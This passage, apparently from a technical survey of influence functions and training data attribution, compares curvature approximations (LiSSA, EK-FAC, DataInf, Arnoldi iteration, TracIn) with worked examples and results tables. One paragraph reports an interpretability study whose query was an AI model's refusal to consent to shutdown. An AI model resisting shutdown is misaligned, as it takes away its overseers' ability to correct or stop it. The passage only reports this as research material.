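Some methods use the empirical Fisher, a matrix that takes less compute and averages the product of each training gradient with itself. In the running example, the empirical Fisher at θ = 4 is 12.5, the mean square of the four gradients, while the true Hessian is 1. Mlodozeniec, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, prefer G because it is exact whenever the outputs are linear in the parameters, whereas the empirical Fisher is exact only when the exponential of the negative loss is linear in them. The true Fisher avoids this problem because its gradients are computed with labels drawn from the model's predictions instead of the training labels.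 For standard classifiers and language models, it equals G.

### Conjugate gradient and LiSSA

Iterative solvers start with a guess for u in (G + λI)u = v, where λ is the damping, and improve it using matrix-vector products. Conjugate gradient chooses each new direction so that moving along it does not undo earlier progress. The method needs accurate products over the full dataset because noise from random batches disrupts it.

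Koh and Liang therefore used LiSSA, the linear time stochastic second-order algorithm. It starts with r₀ = v and repeats

rⱼ = v + [I − α(G̃ + λI)]rⱼ₋₁,

where G̃ is the curvature on a fresh random batch and α is a scale factor. If the process converges, r approaches (1/α)(G + λI)⁻¹v, so the last step is to multiply by α.

In the running example, the query's gradient is 2 and the curvature is 1. With α = ½ and no damping, r goes from 2 to 3, 3.5 and 3.75, approaching 4, and multiplying by ½ gives the correct answer of 2. With α = 3, r goes from 2 to −2, 6 and −10, and diverges. A safe α must be below one over the largest eigenvalue of the damped matrix, but a small α makes convergence slow in flat directions. If the largest eigenvalue is 1,000 and α is 0.001, each step removes only 0.1% of the error in a direction with curvature 1.

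*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) states that accurate results often take thousands of iterations, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. According to *HyperINF* (2024), users often simply assume that LiSSA has converged.

*Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (2022) gives a proof that LiSSA's updates are identical to stochastic gradient descent on the quadratic ½uᵀHu − uᵀv. Klochkov and Liu used this equivalence to choose the settings without trial and error. They estimate the largest eigenvalue and the trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues, from matrix-vector products with random vectors. The scale is then one over the largest damped eigenvalue, and the batch size is at least twice the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue. For λ = 5, they recommend:

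| Model | Parameters | Largest eigenvalue | Scale α | Minimum batch | Minimum steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 270 | 0.003 | 100 images | 150 |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 780 | 0.001 | 30 tokens | 500 |
| Llama-1 | 7 billion | 1,600 | 0.0005 | 50 tokens | 1,000 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 5,600 | 0.0002 | 200 tokens | 2,000 |

They also list a minimum batch of 5 for ResNet-50, but their formula and reported eigenvalue statistics give about 87.

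Batch size matters because the loss on a single batch can be far more curved than the average. Suppose the curvature is 10 on one batch in ten and 0 on the others, for an average of 1. With α = 1 and no damping, LiSSA's estimate is correct on average, but its expected squared error grows at least ninefold with every step.

The number of steps is 2/(αλ), so less damping (a smaller λ) requires more steps. Klochkov and Liu chose λ = 5 for demonstration, but λ = 0.05 would require about 200,000 steps for Mistral. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping after J steps acts like adding about 1/(αJ) to the damping, which mostly shrinks the contribution of flat directions. The whole procedure has to run again for every query.

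### Kronecker-factored curvature

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces G with a matrix that is easy to invert. It first sets the entries that link different layers to zero, leaving one block per layer. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so even its block has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries.

K-FAC then uses the structure of a layer's gradient. For one example, the gradient for each weight is the layer's input a at one end of the weight times the gradient g of the output at the other end. The exact block is the average of aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ, where the Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. K-FAC treats a and g as independent and uses the product of two averages:

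G_layer ≈ A ⊗ S, where A is the average of aaᵀ and S is the average of ggᵀ.

The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so the method only has to invert two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices.

This independence assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose a single weight has input a = 2 and output gradient g = 1 on half the examples, and both are 0 on the rest. The true curvature is the average of a²g², which is 2. K-FAC instead multiplies the average of a² (2) by the average of g² (½), which gives 1.

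Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC, or EK-FAC, keeps the eigenvectors of A ⊗ S but makes another pass over the data to measure the mean squared gradient along each one. In the single-weight example, this gives the right answer of 2. For a full layer, the eigenvectors may point in the wrong directions, and EK-FAC does not correct them. It needs extra memory of about three times the layer's own parameters when the layer has equal numbers of inputs and outputs, and more when they differ.

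### EK-FAC on large language models

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, researchers at Anthropic applied EK-FAC to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. After fitting it once per model, they needed only matrix multiplications for each query. They computed influence through the multilayer perceptron layers, which contain most of the parameters, but not through the attention layers.

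"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" tests EK-FAC by comparing its scores with the proximal Bregman response function, the local target described in the previous section. On small regression and image tasks and on the 810-million-parameter model, EK-FAC correlated with this target about as well as LiSSA did, and both did better than a plain dot product of gradients. EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA when there were several queries. These tests measure how well EK-FAC computes the influence formula, but not how well it predicts the results of retraining.

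Once approximating the inverse took little compute, most of the compute went to the training gradients. Calculating them for the whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining. The researchers tried keeping only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but this would miss influence between texts with similar meanings and different wording. They also compressed the processed query gradients to fit hundreds in memory and compare each training gradient with all of them. They could then scan at least 10 million sequences without filtering by words.

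One query was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to shutdown. For the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the refusal but were otherwise unrelated. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they included a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal asks the crew to stay, and a story about a man struggling to survive in a desert. The assistant was a larger model with further training, so the scores help explain what the pretrained models learned but don't explain why the assistant gave its answer.

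### DataInf and LoGra

Where EK-FAC needs eigenvectors, DataInf has a closed formula. Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, start from the damped empirical Fisher for each layer and swap the order of averaging and inverting:

[(1/n) Σᵢ (gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)]⁻¹ ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ (gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

Here gᵢ is the layer's gradient on example i. Each inverse on the right equals (1/λ)[I − gᵢgᵢᵀ/(λ + ‖gᵢ‖²)], so the method needs only dot products of gradients.

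The swap is an approximation. In the running example, their rule for damping gives λ = 1.25. The left side is 1/13.75, or 0.073, while the right side averages four inverses and gives 0.190. Because the example has only one parameter, the swap multiplies every score by 2.6 and leaves the ranking unchanged. In a model with many parameters, the error differs by direction and can change the ranking.

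DataInf's proven error bound grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer, so Kwon and colleagues recommend the method for LoRA fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. On four language tasks with RoBERTa, DataInf correlated better with the exact formula than LiSSA or a gradient dot product did, though its correlation generally fell as the added matrices grew. However, Kwon and colleagues ran LiSSA for only 10 iterations, and their exact formula also used the empirical Fisher.

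LoGra, introduced in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024), compresses the gradients before any inversion. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes this type of compression, which multiplies a layer's inputs and output gradients each by a small matrix and then combines the results. If each shrinks from 4,096 numbers to 64, the layer's gradient shrinks from about 17 million numbers to 4,096. The curvature matrix for the compressed gradients is small enough to store and invert, and the compressed training gradients can be reused for later queries.

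In the original experiments, the method's accuracy was competitive with that of methods that need more computation in tests that removed data. However, compression keeps only part of each gradient, and Wang and colleagues warn that such projections may discard flat directions that matter for influence.

Liu and colleagues ran several attribution methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters using four H200 GPUs. Each run scored only 512 training sequences, so the experiment measured speed and did not search a full pretraining corpus.

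### Replacing the Hessian with the identity

The approach that requires the least computation replaces H with the identity matrix, which leaves the dot product ∇ℓ(z'; θ)ᵀ∇ℓ(z; θ). An example then counts as helpful if a gradient step on it would also lower the query's loss. This approximation ignores how far the parameters can move before the loss on other examples rises.

Suppose a model has two parameters with curvatures 100 and 1, and the query's gradient is (1, 1). A training example with gradient (10, 1) gets a dot product of 11, and one with gradient (0, 5) gets 5. Dividing each term by its parameter's curvature changes these scores to 1.1 and 5, which reverses the order. When all the curvatures are equal, as in the one-parameter running example, the dot product ranks examples the same way as the full formula.

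### Tests of whether better curvature helps

A more accurate inverse does not necessarily predict retraining better, because the influence formula has other sources of error in neural networks. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Better Hessians Matter*, using networks small enough that they could compute every version of the curvature matrix. They trained the networks on 1,617 8 × 8-pixel images of handwritten digits and retrained about 5,000 times per setting to measure the LDS.

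The true Hessian did best or about as well as G. G without curvature between layers came next, followed by EK-FAC and then K-FAC. The gaps were larger in deeper networks and narrowed as training approached convergence.

Hong and colleagues also measured how much each simplification contributed to the total error in the matrix and to the total drop in LDS. These are the shares for a network with eight hidden layers after 10 and 1,000 passes over the data:

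| Simplification | Error, 10 passes | LDS drop, 10 passes | Error, 1,000 passes | LDS drop, 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss–Newton | 4% | 72% | 0% | 5% |
| Dropping curvature between layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| Full blocks to EK-FAC | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

A small error in the matrix can therefore cause most of the drop in LDS. After 10 passes, switching to G caused 4% of the error but 72% of the drop. This fits the theory, since the part that G leaves out is large when the network still fits its data badly. In every setting in the paper's tables, the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC causes less than half of the drop in LDS, although according to the abstract it causes most of both the error and the loss of accuracy.

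The result for the true Hessian also complicates the usual argument for using G instead. Hong and colleagues used no damping. They inverted every eigenvalue above 0.0001 in absolute value, including negative ones, and ignored the rest. Other cutoffs or ordinary damping might change the ranking.

Wang and colleagues tested ASTRA, which combines EK-FAC with LiSSA, on larger networks. At each step, ASTRA measures how far the current solution is from satisfying (G + λI)u = v, then uses EK-FAC's inverse to compute the correction. Starting from zero, the first step gives EK-FAC's own answer, and later steps correct its errors. EK-FAC evens out the curvature across directions, so a single step size suits them all much better than it does in LiSSA. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations. It used the same step size in all four settings where they compared it with LiSSA, whose best step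 size varied between 0.01 and 1.

ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in most of the reported tests on tabular data, images and text. Its LDS reached about 0.5 in many settings with one model, and often 0.6 with scores averaged over several models. The largest gain was for a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, where averaged ASTRA scores reached an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. EK-FAC makes additional independence assumptions in convolutional layers, which probably explains the size of this gap.

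They also found that the LDS fell substantially when they kept only the directions with the largest eigenvalues, and that it kept rising as the solver made progress in flatter directions. Low-rank methods such as Arnoldi iteration may therefore lose accuracy, because they keep only the directions of strongest curvature.

### The case for the gradient dot product

Yang, Yue and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions* that the simple dot product may beat methods that approximate the inverse. They point out that heavy damping makes the damped inverse nearly proportional to the identity anyway, while light damping may leave the matrix impossible to invert. They also argue that choosing data mainly requires knowing whether an example helps or harms, not the exact size of its effect.

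The dot product and the full influence formula agreed almost perfectly for a logistic regression on 150 points, 10 of them with flipped labels. The next test used a small neural network trained on 200 points arranged in two interlocking half-moons, 20 of them with flipped labels. The dot product clearly separated the mislabelled points from the correct ones, while the influence formula mixed them together.

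Yang and colleagues suggest that errors in approximating the inverse Hessian caused the failure. If so, the experiment shows that a bad approximation can give worse results than leaving the inverse out, which is compatible with ASTRA's results. Wang and colleagues also note published comparisons in which LiSSA did worse than a dot product. The half-moon test measured only how well the scores separate wrong labels from correct ones, whereas the LDS measures how well they predict the effect of changing the training set. Yang and colleagues accept that the dot product can fail when a model has trained too little for its gradients to be stable.

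Evidence from language models favours using curvature. Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the sentences scored highest by three influence methods contained a chosen property, and the dot product was consistently the weakest method. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical properties. TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients of both the training text and the queries, did best on facts. Even so, at most 35% of its ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as a country and its capital.

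Replacing K-FAC with EK-FAC did not clearly improve results in a retrieval test, although it raised the LDS in most of Hong and colleagues' tests. The retrieval test might not have detected an improvement in predicting the results of retraining.

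## Arnoldi iteration, which keeps only the strongest curvature directions

LiSSA has to run again for every query. This is especially slow for self-influence, because each training example is then its own query. Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, avoid the repetition with Arnoldi iteration, a 1951 method for finding eigenvalues of large matrices. They find a few directions in which the training loss curves most, store them, and score every example along those directions alone. (Andrea Schioppa also led the 2023 study of how training runs drift apart.)

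### The algorithm

The method uses the Hessian H only through Hessian-vector products:

1. Draw a random vector with one entry per parameter and scale it to length 1.
2. Multiply the latest vector by H, estimated on a batch of training examples.
3. Subtract the result's components along all the earlier vectors, and record their sizes in a small matrix A.
4. Scale what remains to length 1, add it to the list and return to step 2. Schioppa and colleagues do this 200 times.
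5. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of A, which has only 200 rows and columns.
6. Keep the k eigenvalues that are largest in absolute value, μ₁ to μₖ. Use the stored vectors to turn their eigenvectors into directions in parameter space, g₁ to gₖ. These directions are the rows of a projection matrix G.
7. Multiply the gradients of the training example and the query by G, divide each entry of one result by the matching eigenvalue, and take the dot product.

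The estimated influence is therefore

I(z, z') ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ (gᵢᵀ∇ℓ(z'; θ)) (gᵢᵀ∇ℓ(z; θ)) / μᵢ, summed over the k directions.

The vectors from steps 1 to 4 span a Krylov subspace. Repeated multiplication by H stretches a vector most along the directions of strongest curvature. For example, suppose H has eigenvalues 100, 1 and 0.01, and the starting vector has equal components along the three eigenvectors. One multiplication puts the components in the ratio 100 : 1 : 0.01, and a second makes it 10,000 : 1 : 0.0001. Without step 3, the vectors would soon be almost parallel, and each new one would add little information.

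With step 3, two multiplications produce a 2 × 2 matrix with eigenvalues 99.995 and 0.50. The first is almost exact, while the second blends the two weaker curvatures. A third multiplication would separate them. In a network with millions of parameters, 200 multiplications can resolve only a tiny fraction of the directions, and the strongest usually appear first.

If the directions are chosen at random instead, multiplying one of them by H usually gives a vector outside their span, which distorts any curvature measured within it. On a network small enough for the exact eigenvalues to be known, random projection needed many more directions than Arnoldi iteration to recover the largest eigenvalues.

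### Why further queries take little computation

Steps 1 to 6 involve no query, so they run once, and the user stores G and the k eigenvalues. Each entry of a projected gradient is the slope of an example's loss as the parameters move in one stored direction. Forward-mode automatic differentiation computes this slope alongside the forward pass without forming the full gradient, which saves memory and allows larger batches.

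Each training example is then represented by just k numbers, which the user can store. Ten numbers for each of 100 million examples take 4 gigabytes at four bytes per number. A new query requires k slopes, followed by a dot product of length k with each training example. With LiSSA, it would require a new series of Hessian-vector products and a dot product with the full gradient of every training example. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) adopts the low-rank score as its working definition of influence and calls it "practical influence".

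The set-up is more demanding. For a vision transformer with 300 million parameters, each vector takes 1.2 gigabytes, so 200 vectors take 240 gigabytes. Schioppa and colleagues moved the vectors from the accelerator to the host computer's memory during the set-up. The set-up time grew in proportion to model size and reached 15 hours for this model on a four-core TPUv2. Afterwards, keeping ten directions takes only 12 gigabytes.

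### What truncation leaves out

Suppose a model has three parameters with curvatures 100, 1 and 0.01, and that the training example and the query both have the gradient (1, 1, 0.2). Leaving out the factor 1/n, the contributions to the influence score are:

| Curvature | Full formula | Top two directions | Identity in place of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 0 | 0.04 |
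| **Total** | **5.01** | **1.01** | **2.04** |

Truncation keeps the direction that contributes 0.01 and drops the one that contributes 4. Even ignoring curvature gives a closer answer in this case. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) explains that, in general, the directions with the largest eigenvalues in H have the smallest in H⁻¹, so the method keeps the directions with the least weight in the formula.

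Truncation can also change the ranking. A second training example with gradient (1, 1.2, 0) scores 1.21 with or without truncation. That score is far below the first example's under the full formula, but above it under the truncated one.

Truncation discards less when compared with a damped inverse. With damping of 0.1, the third direction contributes 0.36 instead of 4, and the total falls to 1.28, of which the top two directions supply 0.92. Truncation acts like infinite damping in the directions it drops and no damping in those it keeps.

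### Arguments for truncation

Schioppa and colleagues give two theoretical arguments for keeping the strongest directions. The first concerns the quadratic that the influence formula minimises. Removing z shifts the parameters by approximately the Δ that minimises

Q(Δ) = ½ΔᵀHΔ − (1/n)∇ℓ(z; θ)ᵀΔ.

They show that ignoring the curvature outside the top k directions changes Q(Δ) by at most ½|μₖ₊₁|‖Δ‖², and that an error of size e along the next direction raises Q by ½μₖ₊₁e² above its minimum. An error of a given size therefore raises Q less in a flatter direction.

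But for the same gradient component, truncation makes a larger error along a flatter direction. If the gradient has a component c along a dropped direction with curvature μ, the shift along it should be c/μ (again leaving out 1/n), and truncation sets it to zero. This leaves Q c²/(2μ) above its minimum, an excess that also grows as the direction gets flatter. In the example, the missing shift is 0.2/0.01 = 20. Without it, Q falls by 0.505 instead of 2.505, so about 80% of the possible reduction is lost, the same share that is missing from the influence score.

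Noise is a more convincing reason to drop directions with small curvature. Estimating H from batches introduces errors, and inversion magnifies them most where the curvature is small. If the noise averages zero and is equally large in every direction, the variance of the estimated shift along a direction is proportional to 1/μ². If each curvature in the example could be wrong by 0.005, the second direction's contribution would stay between 0.995 and 1.005, while the third's could be anywhere from 2.7 to 8. Dropping the third direction removes this uncertainty but guarantees an error of 4.

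The assumption of equal noise is doubtful for the Gauss–Newton matrix. Its curvature is never negative on any batch, so it usually varies less between batches in directions where its average is small. Damping also limits the noise and keeps part of the contribution from flat directions.

*Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* offers some experimental support for the noise argument. It compares influence estimates for BART-base (139 million parameters) fine-tuned on small samples of a question-answering dataset with estimates from a much larger sample. Of the four solvers tested, Arnoldi had the smallest error with up to 200 examples and about the same error as the others with more. This fits that argument, since small samples give noisier Hessians. But the reference was another influence estimate, so the test measured how stable the estimates were, not whether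 they predicted the results of retraining. On a second task, text continuation, the errors varied widely and changed little with sample size.

The same paper bounds the truncation error. The squared error in the parameter shift, with each direction weighted by its curvature, is at most the squared length of the full shift times the sum of the dropped eigenvalues. In the example, the bound is 401 × 0.01 = 4.01, and the actual error is 4. The dropped eigenvalue is tiny, but the full shift is very long because the dropped direction is so flat. The bound shrinks quickly with k only if the eigenvalues fall quickly. If they fall as 1/i², doubling k halves the bound, whereas if they fall exponentially, the bound does too.

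Tests against retraining count against truncation, since Wang and colleagues found a substantially lower LDS when they kept only the strongest directions.

### Finding wrong labels in MNIST

Schioppa and colleagues tested the scores mainly by using them to find corrupted data. They changed some labels, ranked the examples by self-influence, and checked whether the wrong labels came first. They report two measures, both out of 100. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label ranks above a randomly chosen correct one. Average precision (AP) is higher when fewer correct labels appear near the top of the ranking. A random order gets an AP roughly equal to the percentage of labels that are wrong.

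The MNIST experiment used a tenth of the data, with 20% of the training images randomly relabelled before training. The first network had about 3,000 parameters, few enough to compute the exact Hessian. It was trained for 500,000 steps with regularisation to meet the formula's assumptions. Arnoldi did better than random projection and improved as it kept more directions, eventually overtaking the exact Hessian. The paper attributes this to eigenvalues near zero, which make the exact inverse unstable, so the result supports its argument about noise.

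The second network had 800,000 parameters and was trained in the ordinary way, with ten passes over the data and no regularisation. The comparison also included two simpler methods. Random projection replaces the eigenvectors with random directions and omits the division by eigenvalues. Random selection computes the gradient dot product over a random subset of the parameters.

| Method | Setting | Scoring time (seconds) | AUC | AP |
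|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSSA | 10 iterations | 4,900 | 98.9 | 95.0 |
| LiSSA | 100 iterations, 10% of parameters | 32,300 | 98.8 | 94.8 |
| TracIn | last checkpoint | 5 | 98.7 | 94.0 |
| TracIn | ten checkpoints | 42 | 99.7 | 98.7 |
| Random projection | 10 directions | 0.2 | 97.2 | 87.7 |
| Random projection | 100 directions | 1.9 | 98.6 | 93.9 |
| Random selection | 10 parameters | 0.1 | 54.9 | 31.2 |
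| Random selection | 100 parameters | 1.8 | 91.8 | 72.6 |
| Arnoldi | 10 directions | 0.2 | 95.0 | 84.0 |
| Arnoldi | 100 directions | 1.9 | 98.2 | 92.9 |

The scoring times leave out Arnoldi's set-up, which took 353 seconds. With 100 directions, Arnoldi scores the data about 2,600 times as fast as the first LiSSA run, but only about 14 times as fast when the set-up is included. With the set-up included, TracIn with ten checkpoints is more than eight times faster than Arnoldi, and it is also more accurate. Arnoldi would take less total time than TracIn only after scoring about nine datasets of this size. Random projection needs no such set-up and did slightly better than Arnoldi.

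Schioppa and colleagues suspected that noisy Hessian-vector products, each computed from only 512 examples, had worsened Arnoldi's results. They repeated the experiment with the full dataset and got almost identical results, so they suggested that methods based on gradient similarity might suit this task better. The LiSSA results also do not show that an accurate inverse Hessian helps, because ten iterations are too few to correct for curvature in flat directions.

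They also tried applying Arnoldi iteration to H⁻¹, whose largest eigenvalues belong to the flattest directions of H. Each multiplication then required 50 iterations of LiSSA, which made the method about 50 times slower. With ten directions the AP was 91.9, compared with 84.0 for the standard method, but with 100 directions it was no better than the standard method. They judged the approach uncompetitive, and Mucsányi and colleagues report that it performs worse, although with ten directions it was more accurate, only slower. Fifty LiSSA iterations also approximate the inverse poorly in the flattest directions, so the experiment doesn't show how well those directions would work if computed accurately.

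The network overfitted when trained for 100 passes without regularisation, and every method did much worse. With 100 directions, Arnoldi's AP fell to 42.3 and random projection's to 43.6, while TracIn with ten checkpoints still reached 72.1. A likely reason is that a network that has memorised wrong labels has small gradients on them by the end of training, so methods that use only the final parameters have little to detect.

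Mucsányi and colleagues point out that finding wrong labels does not require precise influence estimates, which helps explain why random projection does so well.

### Corrupted translations

Curvature made a much larger difference in machine translation. Schioppa and colleagues trained a German–English transformer on the six million sentence pairs of WMT17. They took samples of 4,096 pairs and shuffled the translations of 256 pairs in each sample. The model had not fully converged and was not regularised, so it did not meet the assumptions of the influence formula. The 200 multiplications took 139 minutes.

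These are the AP scores, averaged over five samples. A random order would score about 6.

| Method | Directions or parameters | All layers | Last three decoder layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 100 | 19.7 | 20.1 |
| Random projection | 10 | 31.3 | 23.5 |
| Random projection | 20 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Arnoldi | 10 | 47.8 | 28.1 |
| Arnoldi | 20 | 54.4 | 28.5 |

Restricting the calculation to the last three decoder layers, as people often do to save memory, removed most of Arnoldi's advantage and nearly halved the AP with 20 directions. Feldman and Zhang had earlier found a similar loss on ResNet-50 when they used only the last layer. They conjectured that the network has already memorised the difficult examples by the time the computation reaches that layer.

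The gap between Arnoldi and random projection may not be due to curvature alone. Projecting onto k random directions estimates each gradient's squared length with a typical relative error of √(2/k), or 32% for 20 directions. The translation experiment did not compare Arnoldi with the full gradient dot product, which would have separated this error from the effect of curvature. The same study also used Arnoldi scores to choose training data from 100 million web-crawled sentence pairs.

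### The vision transformer

The largest model was the vision transformer with 300 million parameters. Schioppa and colleagues started from a version trained to have a smoother loss and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, where it classified 98.6% of test images correctly. Fine-tuning ended at a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in some directions. Arnoldi iteration can select these directions because it ranks eigenvalues by absolute value. Their eigenvalues are negative, and dividing by them makes the directions' contribution to self-influence negative, so the researchers kept only positive eigenvalues.

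They gave 10% of the images wrong labels and measured the AP using different shares of the parameters, starting from the top layers:

| Parameters used | Arnoldi, 10 directions | Random projection, 10 | Arnoldi, 20 directions | Random projection, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 64.4 | 62.3 | 61.3 | 62.4 |
| Top 20% | 62.5 | 61.7 | 59.4 | 61.9 |
| All | 57.0 | 59.0 | 57.4 | 59.2 |

The paper describes this as a narrow win for Arnoldi, which has the highest score in the table. But random projection scores higher in four of the six comparisons, including both that use the full model. The standard deviation is about 0.7, so several of these gaps are too small to mean much. Using more of the parameters lowered the scores, whereas in translation it raised them. The paper suggests that curvature may be unnecessary for this model and task.

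The translation and vision experiments both corrupted the data after training, so the models had never fitted the wrong answers. Such examples usually have a high loss and large gradients anyway. Ranking examples by loss would have been a useful baseline, but neither experiment included it.

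## TracIn, which adds up gradient agreement during training

TracIn tracks the query's loss through the training run and attributes each change to the examples used at that step. Unlike the influence formula, it doesn't need a Hessian.

### Deriving the score

Recall that the idealised version uses one example per step. With θₜ for the parameters before step t, Pruthi and colleagues write the influence of a training example z on a query z' as

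Σₜ [ℓ(z'; θₜ) − ℓ(z'; θₜ₊₁)], summed over the steps that use z.

Their lemma is that these scores, summed over all training examples, equal the total fall in the query's loss over T steps, ℓ(z'; θ₀) − ℓ(z'; θ_T). The sum includes every step once, so each intermediate loss appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels, leaving only the first and last losses.

To compute the idealised score, we would have to choose the query before training and measure its loss at every step. A first-order approximation gives a formula that we can apply afterwards:

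1. A step on z changes the parameters by −ηₜ∇ℓ(z; θₜ), where ηₜ is the learning rate.
2. To first order, the query's loss therefore falls by about ηₜ∇ℓ(z'; θₜ)ᵀ∇ℓ(z; θₜ), with an error of order ηₜ².

Adding up these terms gives

TracIn(z, z') = Σₜ ηₜ ∇ℓ(z'; θₜ)ᵀ ∇ℓ(z; θₜ), summed over the steps that use z.

An example scores well if its gradient agreed with the query's gradient whenever the model trained on it.

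### Sharing credit within a batch

Most training runs use batches of b examples, and the idealised definition gives no rule for dividing one change in loss among them. Splitting the change equally would give the same credit to examples that lowered the query's loss and examples that raised it. The first-order version divides naturally because the step is an average of b gradients, so each example receives its own term, (ηₜ/b)∇ℓ(z'; θₜ)ᵀ∇ℓ(z; θₜ).

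Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, justify this division using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that credits each player with the average of what they add to every group they could join. If the loss is linear in the parameters, an example adds the same amount to every group, so its Shapley value is its own TracIn term. The justification therefore depends on how accurate this linear approximation is. For GPT-2, they found that the approximation's relative error in a single step was generally below 10%, and below 4% with a curvature term added.

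### The four-number run

In the running example, the data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, the query is 2, and training starts at θ = 0 with full-batch steps and a learning rate of ½. Each product of gradients is multiplied by ½ ÷ 4 = ⅛. At θ = 0, the query's gradient is −2 and the gradient for the 10 is −10, so the 10 scores 20/8 = +2.5. The first step takes θ to 2, where the model fits the query exactly, so the query's gradient is zero and every example scores 0 in the second step. That step takes θ to 3, where the gradients are 1 and −7 and the 10 scores −0.875.

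The last column gives the leave-one-out influence of the 10 if we train on 1, 2 and 3 for the same number of steps:

| Step | θ before the step | Score of the 10 | TracIn total | Influence by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +2.500 | +2.500 | +0.500 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | +2.500 | −0.375 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.875 | +1.625 | −1.094 |
| 4 | 3.5 | −1.219 | +0.406 | −1.523 |
| 5 | 3.75 | −1.367 | −0.961 | −1.756 |
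| 6 | 3.875 | −1.436 | −2.396 | −1.877 |
| 100 | 4.00 | −1.500 | −143.3 | −2.00 |

The training example 10 helps in a one-step run because it moves θ towards the query faster. It is harmful in any longer run, but its TracIn total stays positive until the fifth step. The total then falls by about 1.5 per step, while the true influence settles at −2.

The two diverge because each step halves the distance between θ and the mean, which undoes half of any earlier push. TracIn ignores this and counts every push in full. At the optimum, the four gradients average to zero but are not zero individually. Every further step therefore subtracts 1.5 from the total for the 10 and adds 0.75 to the total for the 1, 0.5 for the 2 and 0.25 for the 3, although the model no longer changes. The totals level off only if the learning rate shrinks fast enough or if the model fits every example so closely that the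 individual gradients vanish, as they nearly do in some large networks.

This run also has a large first-order error. In the first step, the four scores add up to 4, but the query's loss falls by only 2. Adding the curvature term would reduce the score of the 10 from 2.5 to 1.25 and bring the sum to 2. A smaller learning rate would also shrink this error, but the total would still depend on the length of the run.

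A TracIn score adds up the gradient agreement between a training example and a test example over one training run. It does not predict what would happen if we removed the training example, and scores from runs of different lengths are not on the same scale.

### Checkpoints instead of steps

Replaying every step of a long run is impractical, so Pruthi and colleagues use saved checkpoints θ₁ to θₖ. Their practical version, TracInCP, is

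TracInCP(z, z') = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(z'; θᵢ)ᵀ ∇ℓ(z; θᵢ), summed over the k checkpoints.

The checkpoint version of TracIn assumes that training visits each example once between checkpoints and keeps the learning rate constant in that interval. It uses the gradients at the next checkpoint in place of the gradients when training visited the example.

This loses detail but removes an arbitrary effect of the order in which training visits examples. In the earlier example, the two copies of the number 2 had step-by-step scores of 1.6 and 0.4. TracInCP evaluates every example at every checkpoint, so identical copies always get the same score. It can also score examples outside the training set, as if the model had visited them at each checkpoint.

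Hammoudeh and Lowd note that TracInCP is usually slower than the step-by-step version because it computes a gradient for every training example at each checkpoint. *Traceprop* (2026) points out that these separate passes often take more compute than the fine-tuning they are meant to explain. It instead stores compressed copies of the gradients that training already computes.

The choice of checkpoints can determine the result. In the four-number run, the 10 is the most helpful example at θ = 0 and the most harmful at θ = 4, and every score is zero at θ = 2. Pruthi and colleagues recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, rather than from the very start, when it fluctuates, or after convergence, when gradients are tiny. In their MNIST test, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one did. In *A Snapshot of Influence*,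 Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied TracIn to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from records of its own actions. They saw the same problem near convergence, when most scores settled near zero and noise dominated them.

Even so, *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) and *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) report results for TracIn using only the final checkpoint. With one checkpoint, TracIn is the gradient dot product. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) found that a single-checkpoint dot product had an LDS near zero for a model with 152 million parameters. A method that follows changes through training reached 0.86 to 0.99 over windows of 100 steps. A poor result reported for TracIn may therefore be weak evidence about the version with several checkpoints.

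### Making the dot products smaller

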